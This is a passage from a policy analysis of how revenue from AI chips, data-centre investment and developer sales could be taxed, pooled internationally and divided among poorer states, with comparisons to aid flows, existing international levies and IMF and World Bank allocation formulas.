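The rows of the table describe the same money at different stages. A customer pays Anthropic, Anthropic pays a cloud company for computing power, and the cloud company pays Nvidia for chips. Adding up all three sales would greatly overstate the industry's size. A government could legally charge each sale, but customers and investors would bear all three charges.

The clearest overlap is between chips and data-centre spending. According to secwatch.observer, $60.1 billion of Nvidia's data-centre sales last quarter went to hyperscalers, the companies that run the largest data centres. Fitzgerald (2026) calculated in *Follow the CAPEX* that the four biggest invested more than $210 billion in roughly the same quarter. If those four made all the hyperscaler purchases, Nvidia's chips were nearly 30 percent of their investment.

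A 5 percent charge on both bases would raise $63 billion a year, but the $240 billion a year in chips that Nvidia sells to hyperscalers would be charged twice. If the charge on data centres exempted those chips, it would fall on $588 billion and raise $29 billion, and the two charges together would raise $51 billion. The exemption would have to work through invoices, much as VAT does, because a cloud company's capital spending total doesn't show which chips it includes.

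### Compared with aid, remittances and budgets

Official development assistance, the standard measure of government aid, came to $174.3 billion in 2025, or 0.26 percent of the donors' national income, according to the OECD's *Preliminary official development assistance levels in 2025* (2026). It fell 23.1 percent from 2024 after adjusting for inflation, the largest annual fall on record, and the United States accounted for three-quarters of the decline.

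Only a small part of this money goes directly to the poorest states. Donor countries gave the least developed countries $23.5 billion in bilateral aid, which is aid that does not go through an international body's general budget. The UN's list of these countries is longer than the World Bank's list of low-income countries. The 5 percent chip charge would raise nearly as much as this bilateral aid.

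Bilateral aid to the least developed countries fell by 25.8 percent, or about $8 billion, in 2025. A 1 percent charge on data-centre spending would cover that loss. Replacing the fall in all aid would take about $52 billion a year, and only the higher charge on Nvidia's profit, of those in the table, would raise that much.

The OECD's *ODA projections for 2026 and the near-term* (2026) forecasts that aid will fall to $152 billion in 2026, measured in 2024 prices, and fall further by 2028. It also forecasts that bilateral aid to the least developed countries will drop by another 10.9 percent in 2026. An AI charge that raised $20 billion for these countries might therefore leave them no better off than they were a few years earlier, particularly if donors treated it as a reason to cut aid again.

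Migrants send home much more money than any charge in the table would raise. The World Bank put these remittances at about $685 billion for low- and middle-income countries in 2024. But most of that money goes to middle-income countries such as India and Mexico, and it goes to families with a relative abroad.

Revenue from a modest charge would be largest relative to public spending in very poor states. In a country where average income is $800 a year and the government spends a fifth of that, public spending is $160 per person. The 5 percent chip charge would add $31 per person, an increase of almost 20 percent. A 1 percent royalty on Anthropic's and OpenAI's revenue would add about $1.50 per person, which might pay for some vaccines but would hardly change the budget. These amounts assume that the pool goes only to low-income countries and is divided among them in proportion to population.

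The Windfall Trust guesses that a higher minimum tax would raise $400 billion a year, far more than any of these charges, but that tax would apply to every industry.

### How large AI revenue would have to become

Paying $100 a year for each of 700 million people costs $70 billion a year. The revenue needed to finance it is $70 billion divided by the rate of the charge. The growth rates below start from the combined revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI, $108 billion a year.

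| Share of AI revenue | Revenue needed | Multiple of $108 billion | Time at 30% growth a year | Time if revenue doubles every year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $7 trillion | 65 | 16 years | 6 years |
| 5% | $1.4 trillion | 13 | 10 years | Nearly 4 years |
| 10% | $700 billion | 6.5 | 7 years | Nearly 3 years |

At a rate of 1 percent, AI developers would need revenue equal to roughly 6 percent of current world output. That is conceivable if AI does a large part of the world's work, but no government should rely on it to fund schools. At 10 percent, the revenue needed is much closer to current levels. Anthropic's quarterly revenue was $1.4 billion a year earlier, and OpenAI's was a little over a third of its present level, so their combined revenue grew more than fivefold in twelve months. Another year of growth at that rate would take it to at least $540 billion.

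Anthropic's revenue growth has already slowed, from 144 percent in the second quarter to 47 percent in the third. Even 47 percent a quarter would multiply revenue by 4.7 in a year, a pace that no large company has kept up for long.

The cost of the payment would also grow. If the population of low-income countries rises by 2.5 percent a year, it will grow from 700 million to about 900 million in ten years, and the cost will rise from $70 billion to $90 billion. To cover that, a 5 percent charge would have to apply to $1.8 trillion of revenue, before any allowance for inflation.

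A charge on hardware could raise $70 billion sooner. The rate would need to be about 16 percent of Nvidia's data-centre sales, 8.5 percent of the five firms' capital spending, or 23 percent of Nvidia's operating profit. Several banks expect AI-related capital spending of $1 trillion in 2027, when a 7 percent charge on that spending would be enough.

Hardware may also be a more durable base for a charge than software. In the model by Growiec and colleagues, the share of income going to AI software shrinks towards zero as software becomes abundant, while physical capital keeps a stable share. This holds even if AI remains a tool that people use and never replaces them in every essential task.

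### When AI could finance a basic income

*When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* (Nayebi, 2026) models how capable AI must become before a government could use income from AI to fund a universal basic income. The benchmark is $12,000 a year for each American adult, which would cost about 11 percent of US output. Nayebi presents the model as a stress test of institutions and does not forecast when AI will reach the threshold.

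In the model, machines and software can do 42 percent of the economy's tasks, people do the rest, and AI creates no new tasks. Tasks are hard to substitute for one another, so cheap computer code does not remove the need for nurses. AI capability (γ) measures how productive automation is on the tasks it can do, with γ = 1 representing automation before AI.

Let *b* be the cost of the transfer as a share of output, and *R* the share of output that automated capital earns when γ = 1. The government captures a share Θ of that income through taxes or public ownership, after operating and safety costs take a share *c*. The final term, σ, measures how easily tasks can replace one another. The threshold is then:

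γ\* = [*b* / (Θ × (1 − *c*) × *R*)]^σ

Nayebi sets Θ at 14.5 percent (based on the effective US federal corporate tax rate), *c* at 60 percent and σ at 0.66. The other inputs, including saving and depreciation rates, make *R* about 14 percent. The government therefore starts with 0.145 × (1 − 0.6) × 0.14, or about 0.8 percent of output, and needs 11 percent, which is 13.5 times as much. Raising 13.5 to the power of 0.66 gives a threshold of about 5.6, meaning automation would have to become about 5.6 times as productive on the tasks it can do.

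If the government captured a third of AI income instead, the threshold would fall from 5.6 to 3.2. Nationalisation would lower it further, but each additional increase in the government's share would have a smaller effect. Under different cost assumptions, the 5.6 figure ranges from 4.8 to 7.6. With a smaller transfer of 5 percent of output, the threshold would be 3.3, or 1.9 with one-third capture.

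The 5.6 figure implies that automated capital earns 190 percent of output, which is impossible. The government would need earnings that high to collect 11 percent of output by taking 14.5 percent of the 40 percent of earnings that remains after costs. In Nayebi's production function, the shares of machines and people add up to 100 percent, but the threshold formula holds the ratio of capital to output fixed and lets capability rise without limit.

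With those costs, the government must capture at least 27.5 percent of AI income (11 divided by 40) to finance the transfer. The American, Singaporean, Swedish and Norwegian tax rates that Nayebi compares are all lower. The one-third case works only if automated capital earns 83 percent of output. Nayebi concludes that better public capture can substitute for more capable AI. The arithmetic supports the stronger conclusion that more capable AI would never be enough without better capture or lower costs.

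In the model, the government can fund the transfer sooner if a few companies dominate AI and make large excess profits, because there is more profit to take. Competition that drives prices down helps customers but shrinks those profits. Nayebi does not treat this as an argument for monopoly, since concentration also leaves customers and governments dependent on a few suppliers.

Nayebi calibrates the model to the United States and has the country pay a basic income to its own residents. Paying $100 per person in low-income countries would cost $70 billion, about 2 percent of the cost of that basic income. Nayebi's rule for smaller transfers would put the threshold at about 0.45, below the level of automation before AI, so the United States could afford the payment without any further progress in AI. But the government already spends what it raises by taxing existing capital, and $70 billion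 is more than twice the $29 billion it gave in aid in 2025.

### Lower prices, slower investment, avoidance and reduced use

A forecast of AI revenue can be wrong in several ways at once. In the case where developers earn $1.4 trillion, a 5 percent royalty raises $70 billion. The changes below are illustrative assumptions, because no country has yet collected such a royalty.

| Change | Royalty raised | Per person |
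|---|---|---|
| None | $70 billion | $100 |
| Prices halve and use rises by 50% | $52.5 billion | $75 |
| Slower investment leaves sales 30% lower | $49 billion | $70 |
| A fifth of sales escape the charge | $56 billion | $80 |
| The charge itself reduces sales by 5% | $66.5 billion | $95 |
| All four together | $28 billion | $40 |

Together, these changes remove 60 percent of the scheme's revenue, though none would ruin it alone. To restore the $100 payment, the royalty would have to rise to about 12.5 percent, which would probably increase avoidance and reduce use further. Without a higher royalty, developers' revenue before these losses would have to reach $3.5 trillion.

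Falling prices have not reduced developers' revenue so far. Anthropic estimated that price cuts and discounts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, roughly 5 percent of second-quarter revenue. Its revenue still grew by $5.4 billion because customers used so much more. OpenAI's revenue also recovered as it cut prices aggressively. Revenue could fall later, when customers have moved most of the work they can to AI and price cuts bring in less new use.

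Slower investment would reduce revenue from a chip charge first. If hyperscalers bought a third fewer chips from Nvidia, the 5 percent charge would raise $17.5 billion instead of $21.5 billion, probably within a year or two. Royalty revenue would fall later, as developers ran out of computing power to sell. In a sign of strain, stock markets fell sharply in late October, partly over the scale of the spending. But companies have signed contracts that make a sudden stop expensive. Anthropic alone has committed to spend $895.4 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure, including $70 billion in the next twelve months.

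The charge on Nvidia's profit, the largest in the table, would lose the most revenue from price cuts. Suppose competition forced Nvidia to halve its data-centre prices while it sold the same number of chips at the same cost. Its annual sales and operating profit would each fall by $215 billion, taking profit from $310 billion to $95 billion. The 5 percent charge on sales would still raise $10.8 billion, half as much as before. Revenue from the 25 percent charge on profit would fall by more than two-thirds, from $77.5 billion to less than $24 billion.

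## Collecting the money and passing it across borders

AI revenue can reach other states through four channels. Each state can tax AI within its own borders and keep the money. A frontier state can levy a tax and pass on a fixed share of the revenue. An international body can bill companies directly. Or a treaty can set *assessed contributions*, which are dues each state owes under a formula and can finance however it likes.

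| Channel | Legal step | Auditor | Where payment can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| National taxes, no pool | A tax law in each country | That country's tax authority | At the company, if it has no assets there |
| Tax and remit | A tax law in the frontier state, plus a law or treaty fixing the share | The frontier state's tax authority | At its treasury |
| International billing | A treaty, plus national laws that make the bills enforceable | The international body | At the company, or in its home country's courts |
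| Assessed contributions | A treaty with a formula, plus a budget vote in each paying state | Inspectors who check the figures in the formula | At the legislature |

### From the company to the pool

Some national taxes already exist because they need no international agreement. A tax authority can order local banks and card companies to withhold tax from payments to a foreign developer. But the banks may not know which payments are for AI, and some customers pay with foreign cards. The authority also needs the developer's home country to confirm the figures. The UN tax convention might help with confirming them, but it would not create a shared pool of revenue.

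If the United States put a 5 percent levy on Nvidia's data-centre sales and sent a fifth of the proceeds abroad, the transfers would total about $4.3 billion a year at the late-2026 pace of sales. The Internal Revenue Service could check Nvidia's invoices with powers that no international body has. The recipients would see only the total, so they would need at least a certified annual account, preferably from an auditor outside the American government.

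The weak point is the US Treasury, because the Constitution lets money leave it only under an appropriation made by law. If Congress had to approve the remittance every year, it could stop the payments by not voting. A permanent appropriation would be safer, and a law requiring Nvidia to pay the pool's fifth directly into the pool's account would be safer still. Congress could end either arrangement, but only by passing another law.

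An international body that bills companies cannot seize their bank accounts, so it depends on national courts. The International Oil Pollution Compensation Funds, which pay for damage from tanker spills, collect their money this way. Member states, which do not include the United States, report which companies received more than 150,000 tonnes of oil by sea in a year. The Funds then invoice those companies by the tonne, and the states must make sure they pay. Nearly all do. The International Seabed Authority is supposed to collect royalties from companies that mine the deep ocean under contract with it, but it has yet to receive any.

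A body that billed AI companies would also need to see their accounts and perhaps their computing logs. Neither American nor Chinese developers would want auditors from the other country to see these records. Each government would probably insist on auditing its own companies, leaving the international body with little to do beyond billing them.

Assessed contributions can be calculated without the company's books if inspectors can measure the quantities in the formula some other way. But the money need not come from AI revenue. The United States could pay its dues from income tax or borrowing, and its AI companies might contribute nothing. Enforcement is also weak. A UN member that falls two years behind on its dues can lose its vote in the General Assembly, but the UN cannot make it pay. A frontier state that pays into an AI pool and receives nothing from it would have little reason to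 care about losing its vote on how to spend the money.

Payments out of the pool can also be blocked. Most dollar payments pass through American banks, so the United States could stop a transfer to a government under sanctions even if China had contributed the money. Keeping each payer's contribution in its own currency would limit that power to the dollar part of the pool.

### A contribution formula for payer states

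Let *T* be the total that all payer states owe in a year. Let *c* be one state's share of the payers' compute and *r* its share of their AI revenue. A weight *w*, between 0 and 1, sets how much compute counts. The state owes:

*T* × [*w* × *c* + (1 − *w*) × *r*]

Suppose the total is $20 billion and there are three payers: a large frontier state, a smaller frontier state, and a country that develops no frontier models but hosts many data centres. The shares below are invented.

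| | Share of compute | Share of AI revenue | Bill by compute (*w* = 1) | Equal weights (*w* = 0.5) | Bill by revenue (*w* = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large frontier state | 70% | 80% | $14 billion | $15 billion | $16 billion |
| Smaller frontier state | 20% | 18% | $4 billion | $3.8 billion | $3.6 billion |
| Host of data centres | 10% | 2% | $2 billion | $1.2 billion | $0.4 billion |

Switching from the revenue key to the compute key changes the frontier states' bills by about an eighth or less, but multiplies the host's bill by five. A host with 5 million people would owe $400 per person under the compute key and $80 under the revenue key. It could tax its data centres to raise the money, but some would then move to a country outside the agreement.

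Each state's bill under the compute key also depends on how the formula assigns chips to states. In a joint statement published by the Association for Progressive Communications, two campaign coalitions say that a handful of American and Chinese companies control over 90 percent of global AI data-centre capacity. If companies from the large frontier state own nine-tenths of the chips in the host country, and the formula counts chips by the owner's nationality instead of their location, the host's share of compute falls from 10 percent to 1 percent and its bill from $2 billion to $200 million. The large frontier state's bill rises to $15.8 billion, close to what it would owe under the revenue key. For the host, the rule for assigning chips matters as much as the choice between compute and revenue. Rented chips are harder to assign, since a chip can stand in Norway, belong to an Irish subsidiary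 and train a model for a company in California.

Counting chips by owner rather than location seems fairer and removes the reward for moving them to a country outside the agreement, but it requires a registry that traces ownership through subsidiaries. Basing payments on revenue requires the same tracing, because a developer can book its sales almost anywhere. Rising Flame's *Algorithmic Value and Global Fiscal Coordination*, a summary of a 2025 policy brief written for the G20 process, recommends designing AI taxes around corporations rather than machines, which would favour using revenue. But developers that give their models away earn little from each chip, so their state would pay less under a revenue-based formula than another state with the same computing power.

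Governments would also be reluctant to report their compute, because the figure reveals something about their military strength. An agreement to limit AI development would need that figure anyway, and the same inspections could then be used to check the limits and calculate the levy. A state that hid chips to escape the limits would also lower its levy, so finding them would help enforce both.

A fixed total gives the payers a reason to check one another. If the smaller frontier state hid half its compute, its bill under the compute key would fall from $4 billion to $2.2 billion. The large frontier state would pay about $1.6 billion more and the host $0.2 billion more. If each state instead owed a fixed sum per unit of compute, the pool would shrink by $2 billion but no other state's bill would rise, so only the recipients would have much reason to complain.

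The same rule makes withdrawal more damaging. If the smaller frontier state left, the large one would owe $17.5 billion instead of $14 billion, and would probably consider leaving too. The treaty could keep the total fixed when a member cheats but reduce it when one withdraws. The UN protects large payers by capping any member's share of its regular budget at 22 percent, but the treaty could not do the same, because three payers at 22 percent each would cover only two-thirds of the total.

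### What existing levies have raised

Four small international levies give some evidence about which designs bring in money.

| Levy | Compulsory? | Point of collection | Expected | Raised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cali Fund, on genetic sequence data | No | The company sends money if it chooses | About $1 billion a year | $7,085 in 20 months |
| Adaptation Fund, on carbon credits | Yes | A UN body keeps 2% of the credits when it issues them | $80 million to $300 million a year up to 2012 | A little over $200 million in all |
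| Air-ticket levy for Unitaid | Yes, under national law | The airline adds it to the ticket | About €200 million a year in France | Over $2.5 billion since 2006, from all countries |
| WHO influenza framework | A condition of using its virus-sharing network | WHO invoices manufacturers | $28 million a year | Most of it |

The Cali Fund is the closest of the four to a voluntary royalty on AI. Companies use *digital sequence information*, meaning genetic data from plants, animals and microbes, to develop drugs, cosmetics and crops. Those that profit from it should pay the fund 1 percent of their profits or 0.1 percent of their revenue. IDDRI, a think tank in Paris, estimates that the relevant industries had over $1.5 trillion in revenue in 2024, so the 0.1 percent rate would raise over $1.5 billion a year if every company paid.

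Only three companies had paid by October 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Why is landmark UN biodiversity fund nearly empty?* (2026). The British firms Prozomix and TierraViva AI gave $5,000 and $1,000, and the Belgian firm E-BIOM gave $1,085. Two others had pledged $3,571 between them.

A drug company with $10 billion in revenue would owe $10 million, but a rival could ignore the fund and pay nothing. Juliette Landry of IDDRI told The Straits Times that such a company may well ask why it should pay when its competitors do not. Companies also want to know how the fund will spend their money, and whether national authorities will charge them again for the same data. The pharmaceutical industry's federation objects that the scheme overlaps with existing law and does not reflect how companies discover medicines. Some of these complaints may be sincere, but a company can avoid paying without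 resolving any of them because, as IDDRI points out, it can claim that it does not use the data.

Governments met in Yerevan in October 2026 and left the basis of the fund largely unchanged. The president's draft decision, *Digital sequence information on genetic resources* (Convention on Biological Diversity), reaffirms the rates as "indicative" and sets up a working group to report to the next summit. Carbon Brief's *COP17* (2026) says that summit will take place in Quito in 2028. The draft would allow early payments from the fund if it reaches $150 million, which would take about 35,000 years at the pace of its first 20 months.

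The draft's most promising idea is an annual certificate for companies that pay. If governments accepted the certificate in place of their own charges and permits, companies would get some legal certainty in return. The draft includes a question to governments about what legal effect the certificate should have, so for now it would do little more than show that a company has paid.

The World Health Organization's influenza framework, adopted in 2011, also charges companies for the use of biological material. A network of laboratories in member states collects flu viruses and passes them to manufacturers, which need them to make vaccines and tests. In return, the manufacturers that use the network together owe about $28 million a year, half of what the network cost to run when the framework began. A formula based on sales of flu products sets each manufacturer's share. Manufacturers have paid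 well over $200 million since 2012, most of what they owed.

WHO's network can withhold the virus samples that vaccine makers need, as well as a working relationship with the laboratories that supply them. The Cali Fund, by contrast, cannot stop a company that has not paid from using genetic sequences, because anyone can download them from a public database. AI has products of both kinds. A government can hold back a shipment of chips or an export licence until the buyer pays, and a cloud company can cut off a customer, but nobody can withhold an open model that has already spread to thousands of computers.

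The air-ticket levy relies on national law instead. France introduced it in 2006, and South Korea, Chile and several African countries adopted similar charges. The airline collects a few euros when it sells a ticket, and passengers cannot board without one, so nobody has to find the payer afterwards. The money helps finance Unitaid, an organisation that buys and develops treatments for diseases such as HIV and malaria. The United Nations' *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025) reports that the levy has raised over $2.5 billion since 2006, or about $130 million a year.

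A state that collects the money can keep some of it instead of passing it on. France capped the part of its airline ticket levy reserved for development at €210 million a year. In 2025 it raised the charge on an economy ticket within Europe from €2.63 to €7.40 to help its own budget. A frontier state that taxed AI and sent the pool a fixed amount could also keep the revenue from any increase. The agreement should therefore set the pool's share as a percentage of everything the tax raises, including any later increases.

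The Adaptation Fund, which helps poor countries cope with climate change, collected its levy even more securely and still ran short. Under the Kyoto Protocol, projects that cut emissions in developing countries earned carbon credits, which companies in rich countries could buy. The UN board that issued the credits kept 2 percent for the fund before the project's owners received any, so the levy was almost impossible to avoid. The World Bank then sold the fund's share. But demand for credits collapsed, and their price fell from around $20 in 2008 to less than $1 by the end of 2012. The fund has since relied mainly on government donations, and in recent years it has missed its target of $300 million a year.

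A compulsory levy therefore gets collected, but what it collects can still lose value. An AI pool that received chip-hours or company shares would run the same risk as the Adaptation Fund. A percentage of chip sales would at least bring in cash immediately.

The levies that worked are all small. A 5 percent charge on Nvidia's data-centre sales would raise about 165 times as much each year as the ticket levy. Companies may spend heavily to defeat a charge that large, even if they tolerate a small one. States led by the United States blocked a compulsory levy on shipping emissions before any ship had paid it.

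### The proposed UN fund for AI

The main UN proposal for financing AI in poor countries follows the voluntary model. In September 2024 the UN's High-level Advisory Body on AI, a group of outside experts, recommended a global fund to give every country some basic AI capacity. Governments then asked the Secretary-General, António Guterres, for "innovative voluntary financing options". *Objective 5.9*, a UN progress-tracking page, marks this milestone as completed, but the milestone required only the submission of a report.

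That report, from July 2025, proposes a Global Fund for AI with an initial $1 billion to $3 billion. Over two to four years, the fund would help countries with almost no AI capacity to obtain computing power, data, trained people, models and a national strategy. Most of these countries would be among the 92 states that the UN classes as least developed, landlocked or small islands. If $3 billion were spread evenly over all 92 for four years, each would get about $8 million a year. The fund could be temporary, with a plan to close it once it had met its goals, whereas a share of AI revenue would continue as long as the revenue did.

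Governments and philanthropists would provide most of the money. The report also lists other possible sources, including donations from digital-asset exchanges and the cancellation of debts if the debtor invests the same amount in AI. The source closest to a levy is a group of large technology platforms that would donate perhaps 0.01 to 0.05 percent of the value of their transactions. Raising $3 billion at the higher rate would require $6 trillion of transactions. The same rate would raise $54 million a year if applied to the combined revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI, which is about $108 billion a year.

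The United Nations report cites the air-ticket levy as an inspiration for this donation, along with the charges that telephone companies pay to extend service to remote areas. Both are normally compulsory, which makes them awkward comparisons for a voluntary payment. The Cali Fund is a better guide to what happens when companies can choose whether to pay.

Another of the report's models, the International Finance Facility for Immunisation, has a stronger legal basis. Donor governments made legally binding pledges to it, lasting 10 to 20 years, to pay for vaccines. The World Bank helped turn the pledges into bonds, and the vaccine alliance Gavi could spend the proceeds immediately, which nearly doubled its funding in the first five years. The report suggests similar bonds for AI. A government could refuse to pledge, but once it had signed, withholding the money would break a contract and alarm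 the bondholders. This makes the funding more secure than annual donations, although the bonds only bring forward money that governments have already agreed to give.

At the AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Guterres called for a $3 billion fund, according to the South Centre. That is about 0.7 percent of Nvidia's annual data-centre sales at their latest pace. In July he told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that without international cooperation, AI could widen global inequality, according to Global Issues' *Guterres* (2026).

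As of early December 2026, no government or company appears to have publicly pledged a specific sum to the fund. An African summit in 2025 resolved to create a larger AI fund of $60 billion, but according to the UN report, several such announcements did not clearly identify who would pay. The UN can next formally consider the proposal at the 2027 review of the Global Digital Compact, the agreement in which governments asked for the voluntary options.

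## Dividing the pool between states

The states that set up the pool have to agree on who may draw on it and how to calculate each share. A very small country can receive $9 million or $2.5 billion from the same $10 billion pool, depending on the formula.

### Who is eligible

Low income is not enough as a test of eligibility, because China, one of the main payers, might pass it. China has about 1.4 billion people and an average income of roughly $14,000. If shares were proportional to population divided by income, it would receive as much as a country of 200 million people with an average income of $2,000. The simplest solution is to bar frontier states from receiving anything. A smaller payer, such as a country that hosts data centres, could receive its share minus what it owes.

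It is harder to decide whether recipients must promise not to develop frontier AI. The promise might be worth having even from Chad, which would give up nothing by signing today because it has no prospect of training a frontier model. A foreign company could build a data centre there to escape limits elsewhere, and the cost of training a model of any given ability keeps falling, so a promise signed in 2026 could matter by 2036 even if it has no effect at first.

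The condition also carries risks for the recipient. Dennis and colleagues warn that restrictions on developing competing models could stop a country from building its own technology, and that a country that had planned around the benefits could end up more vulnerable than before if a frontier state suddenly withdrew them. The promise would therefore need a narrow limit that inspectors can measure, such as a cap on the computation used in a training run, set high enough for Chad to train models in its own languages.

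If the payment compensates states for holding back, a state that never could have developed frontier AI has no claim, since it gives nothing up. But nobody can reliably tell which states those are. The United Arab Emirates has about 11 million people and would once have looked like a state that could only buy AI, yet its companies are now trying to develop frontier AI. Money, cheap power and hired engineers can change a country's prospects within a few years.

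Eligibility should depend on the purpose of the money. Any state outside the frontier could draw on money meant to reduce poverty, whether or not it had promised restraint. Only states that had signed such a promise and let inspectors check compliance could draw on money meant to reward restraint.

### Six possible criteria

The simplest rule gives every state an equal share. It follows the legal principle that states are equals, requires no statistics, and gives even a tiny country enough money to be useful. But it treats people very unequally. If Tuvalu and India received the same sum, each Tuvaluan would get more than 100,000 times as much as each Indian.

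Dividing by population treats people equally instead. This fits Gabriel and Kasirzadeh's view that everyone has a moral claim to benefit from advanced technology. But it allots as much for a person in Switzerland as for one in Burundi, and it gives governments a financial incentive to inflate their census counts.

The case for favouring low-income states is that a dollar does more good for poorer people. These states may also gain less from AI, or gain later, because many of their people lack computers and reliable internet. But a formula based on average income would mostly miss very poor people in countries with higher averages, and a country with an income of $10,000 per head can have millions of them.

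A fourth criterion is the share of jobs exposed to AI. Dennis and colleagues point out that automation could erode the advantage that many poorer countries have in labour-intensive work, so a country that depends on call centres might reasonably ask for compensation. Nayebi suggests estimating exposure from workforce surveys, data on which firms adopt AI, and studies of individual tasks. But exposed jobs are not necessarily lost, and Nayebi notes that many current AI systems help workers rather than replace them. Rich countries also have more office jobs, so the criterion would tend to send money to them. Actual job losses would be a fairer measure, but a government would have to show that AI caused them.

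Countries could also be paid for the data and users they contribute. Developers trained their models on writing from all over the world, and users' subscriptions pay for the models, so the countries that supply the writing or the users have some claim to the proceeds. However, nobody can say how much of a model's value came from Peru, or whether a Spanish sentence on the internet belongs to Peru or to Spain. Users are easier to count, but paying by the number of users favours countries where people can already afford AI. Letting each country keep part of the charge on its own customers would be a simpler way to reward use.

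The last criterion is the capability that a state gives up. It is the only one of the six that directly rewards restraint, and it would favour countries with the money, engineers and electricity to build that capability. Nobody has settled how to price a capability that a state never built, and the state has a strong incentive to exaggerate its value.

### The formula

Most of these criteria fit into one formula. Let *P* be a state's population, *y* its average income and *f* any further factor, such as exposed jobs or forgone capability. The state's weight is:

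*w* = *P* × *y*^(−*b*) × *f*

Each state's share of the pool is its weight divided by the sum of all recipients' weights. The shares add up to 100 percent, so when one state's share rises, the combined share of the others falls.

The exponent *b* controls how strongly the formula favours poor countries. If *b* is 0, a person in a country with an average income of $50,000 receives the same amount as a person in a country with an average income of $2,000. If *b* is 0.5, the person in the richer country receives 20 cents for every dollar the other receives. This falls to 4 cents if *b* is 1, and to less than a fifth of a cent if *b* is 2. If *b* were negative, people in rich countries would receive more.

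Economists often assume that an extra dollar is worth twice as much to someone with half the income. On that assumption, *b* = 1 pays people in proportion to what a dollar is worth to them. But a small pool would do the most good if the fund gave all of it to the poorest countries until their incomes caught up with the next poorest, which $10 billion a year would never achieve.

Population can have an exponent too. In the formula above it is 1, so a country with ten times as many people as another receives ten times as much. If the exponent were 0.5, the larger country would receive 3.2 times as much, or about a third as much per person as the smaller one. An exponent below 1 helps small states, but it also rewards states for splitting up. If a country of 200 million people became ten countries of 20 million, their combined weight would more than triple.

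### Four states and $10 billion

Suppose that four states share a pool of $10 billion a year:

- a large poor state, with 200 million people and an income of $2,000 per head
- a smaller poor state, with 20 million people and the same income
- a rich state, with 60 million people and an income of $50,000 per head
- a very small state, with 1 million people and an income of $10,000 per head

Dividing the pool by population over income means setting *b* to 1 and leaving out *f*. The large poor state's weight is then 200 million divided by 2,000, or 100,000. The other weights are 10,000, 1,200 and 100, in the order of the list. All four add up to 111,300, so the large poor state gets about 90 percent of the pool.

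| | Equal shares | By population | By population divided by income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large poor state | 25%, $2.5 billion | 71%, $7.1 billion | 90%, $9.0 billion |
| Smaller poor state | 25%, $2.5 billion | 7%, $712 million | 9%, $898 million |
| Rich state | 25%, $2.5 billion | 21%, $2.1 billion | 1%, $108 million |
| Very small state | 25%, $2.5 billion | 0.4%, $36 million | 0.1%, $9 million |

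Equal shares give $2,500 to each person in the very small state and $12.50 to each person in the large poor one. Dividing by population gives everyone about $36. Weighting each state by its population divided by its income gives people in both poor states about $45, people in the very small state $9, and people in the rich state $1.80.

The formula in the last column is clearly the best of the three at reducing poverty, but it would do almost nothing to stop states from building frontier AI. The rich state, with an economy of $3 trillion a year, is by far the most able of the four to train a frontier model. It would receive $108 million under this formula. That is too little to persuade its government to give up an AI industry, since it would buy only about 3,600 AI chips at $30,000 each.

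Lowering *b* doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the rich state would accept $3 billion a year. Even at *b* = 0 it receives only $2.1 billion, so to reach $3 billion the formula would have to pay more per person in the rich state than in the poor ones. It would also pay every other rich country at the same rate, including those that never intended to build frontier AI.

### Formulas already in use

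The IMF, which lends to governments in financial trouble, divides money in roughly the opposite way. Each member has a *quota*, which sets how much it pays in, how much it can borrow and how many votes it has. Quotas also determine how the IMF distributes *special drawing rights* (SDRs), reserve assets that a government can exchange for dollars or other currencies.

In August 2021 the IMF issued about $650 billion of special drawing rights (SDRs), its largest allocation ever. About $275 billion went to emerging and developing countries, including only $21 billion to low-income ones, according to the IMF (2021). The allocation came to roughly $15 per person in low-income countries (a group the IMF defines more broadly than the World Bank does) and more than $300 per person in advanced economies. Rich countries can lend their SDRs to others. In the sixteen months before the allocation, some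 members had pledged to lend $24 billion to an IMF trust for poor countries, but those countries must repay what they borrow from it.

A 2008 formula guides the quotas. According to the IMF, it gives 50 percent of the weight to a country's output, 30 percent to its openness to trade and finance, 15 percent to how much its external income varies, and 5 percent to its reserves. It then raises the result to the power of 0.95, which slightly increases the shares of small economies. Since output is population multiplied by income per person, the main part of this formula resembles the formula above with *b* at −1.

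*A Challenging Imperative* (Colodenco, Asef Horno and Zucker-Marques, 2025) shows that the choice of statistics also favours advanced economies. The openness measure counts some cross-border flows twice, and most of the output measure uses market exchange rates, which make poor economies look smaller than they do when output is adjusted for local prices.

An AI pool would face the same choice between exchange rates, but the effect would be the opposite. Adjusting for local prices raises poor countries' measured income, so a formula that favours low incomes would pay those countries less. If the adjustment tripled measured income in the two poor states and left the rich state's unchanged, the rich state's share of the pool would rise from 1 percent to about 3 percent.

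The IMF's division of quotas and votes has also been hard to change. Germany's quota equals that of all of Africa, according to Colodenco and colleagues. China produces over 18 percent of world output but has about 6 percent of the votes, while Japan produces 3.5 percent and has slightly more votes than China. Any change needs 85 percent of the votes, so the United States, with 16.5 percent, can veto it. If members applied the existing formula strictly, the United States would fall to about 14 percent and lose its veto, but the poorest countries would also lose shares because their economies have grown slowly.

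In December 2023 IMF members approved a 50 percent increase in all quotas, which left their shares unchanged. The Pioneer's *BRICS seeks bigger say in World Bank, IMF, slams unilateral tariffs* (2026) reports that even this increase had not taken effect nearly three years later. An AI treaty should therefore update the population and income figures in its formula automatically, without a vote.

The World Bank's fund for the poorest countries, the International Development Association (IDA), comes closer to what a poverty pool would need. It has $100 billion for the three years to mid-2028 and divides about two-thirds of that among 78 countries, mostly by formula. The World Bank Independent Evaluation Group's *Evaluation of the International Development Association Country Allocation System* (2026) sets out the formula:

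population × income per head^(−0.125) × performance rating^3

Income affects a country's allocation much less than its rating does. Halving a country's income raises its allocation by only 9 percent, whereas raising its rating from 3 to 4 more than doubles it. The rating mainly reflects how well the government manages public money and institutions. IDA has reduced the rating's influence over time by cutting its exponent from 5 to 4 and then to 3. With an exponent of 5, raising the rating from 3 to 4 would have more than quadrupled the allocation per head.

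IDA favours poor countries mostly by excluding the others. The World Bank's *Resource Management* gives an income limit of $1,335 per head for the 2025 fiscal year, and a country must also be unable to borrow on market terms. All four states in the example are above that limit, although IDA makes exceptions for some small states. The drawback of a strict limit is that a country just above it gets nothing while a country just below it gets a full share. A formula with a larger *b* and no limit would reduce payments gradually as income rises.

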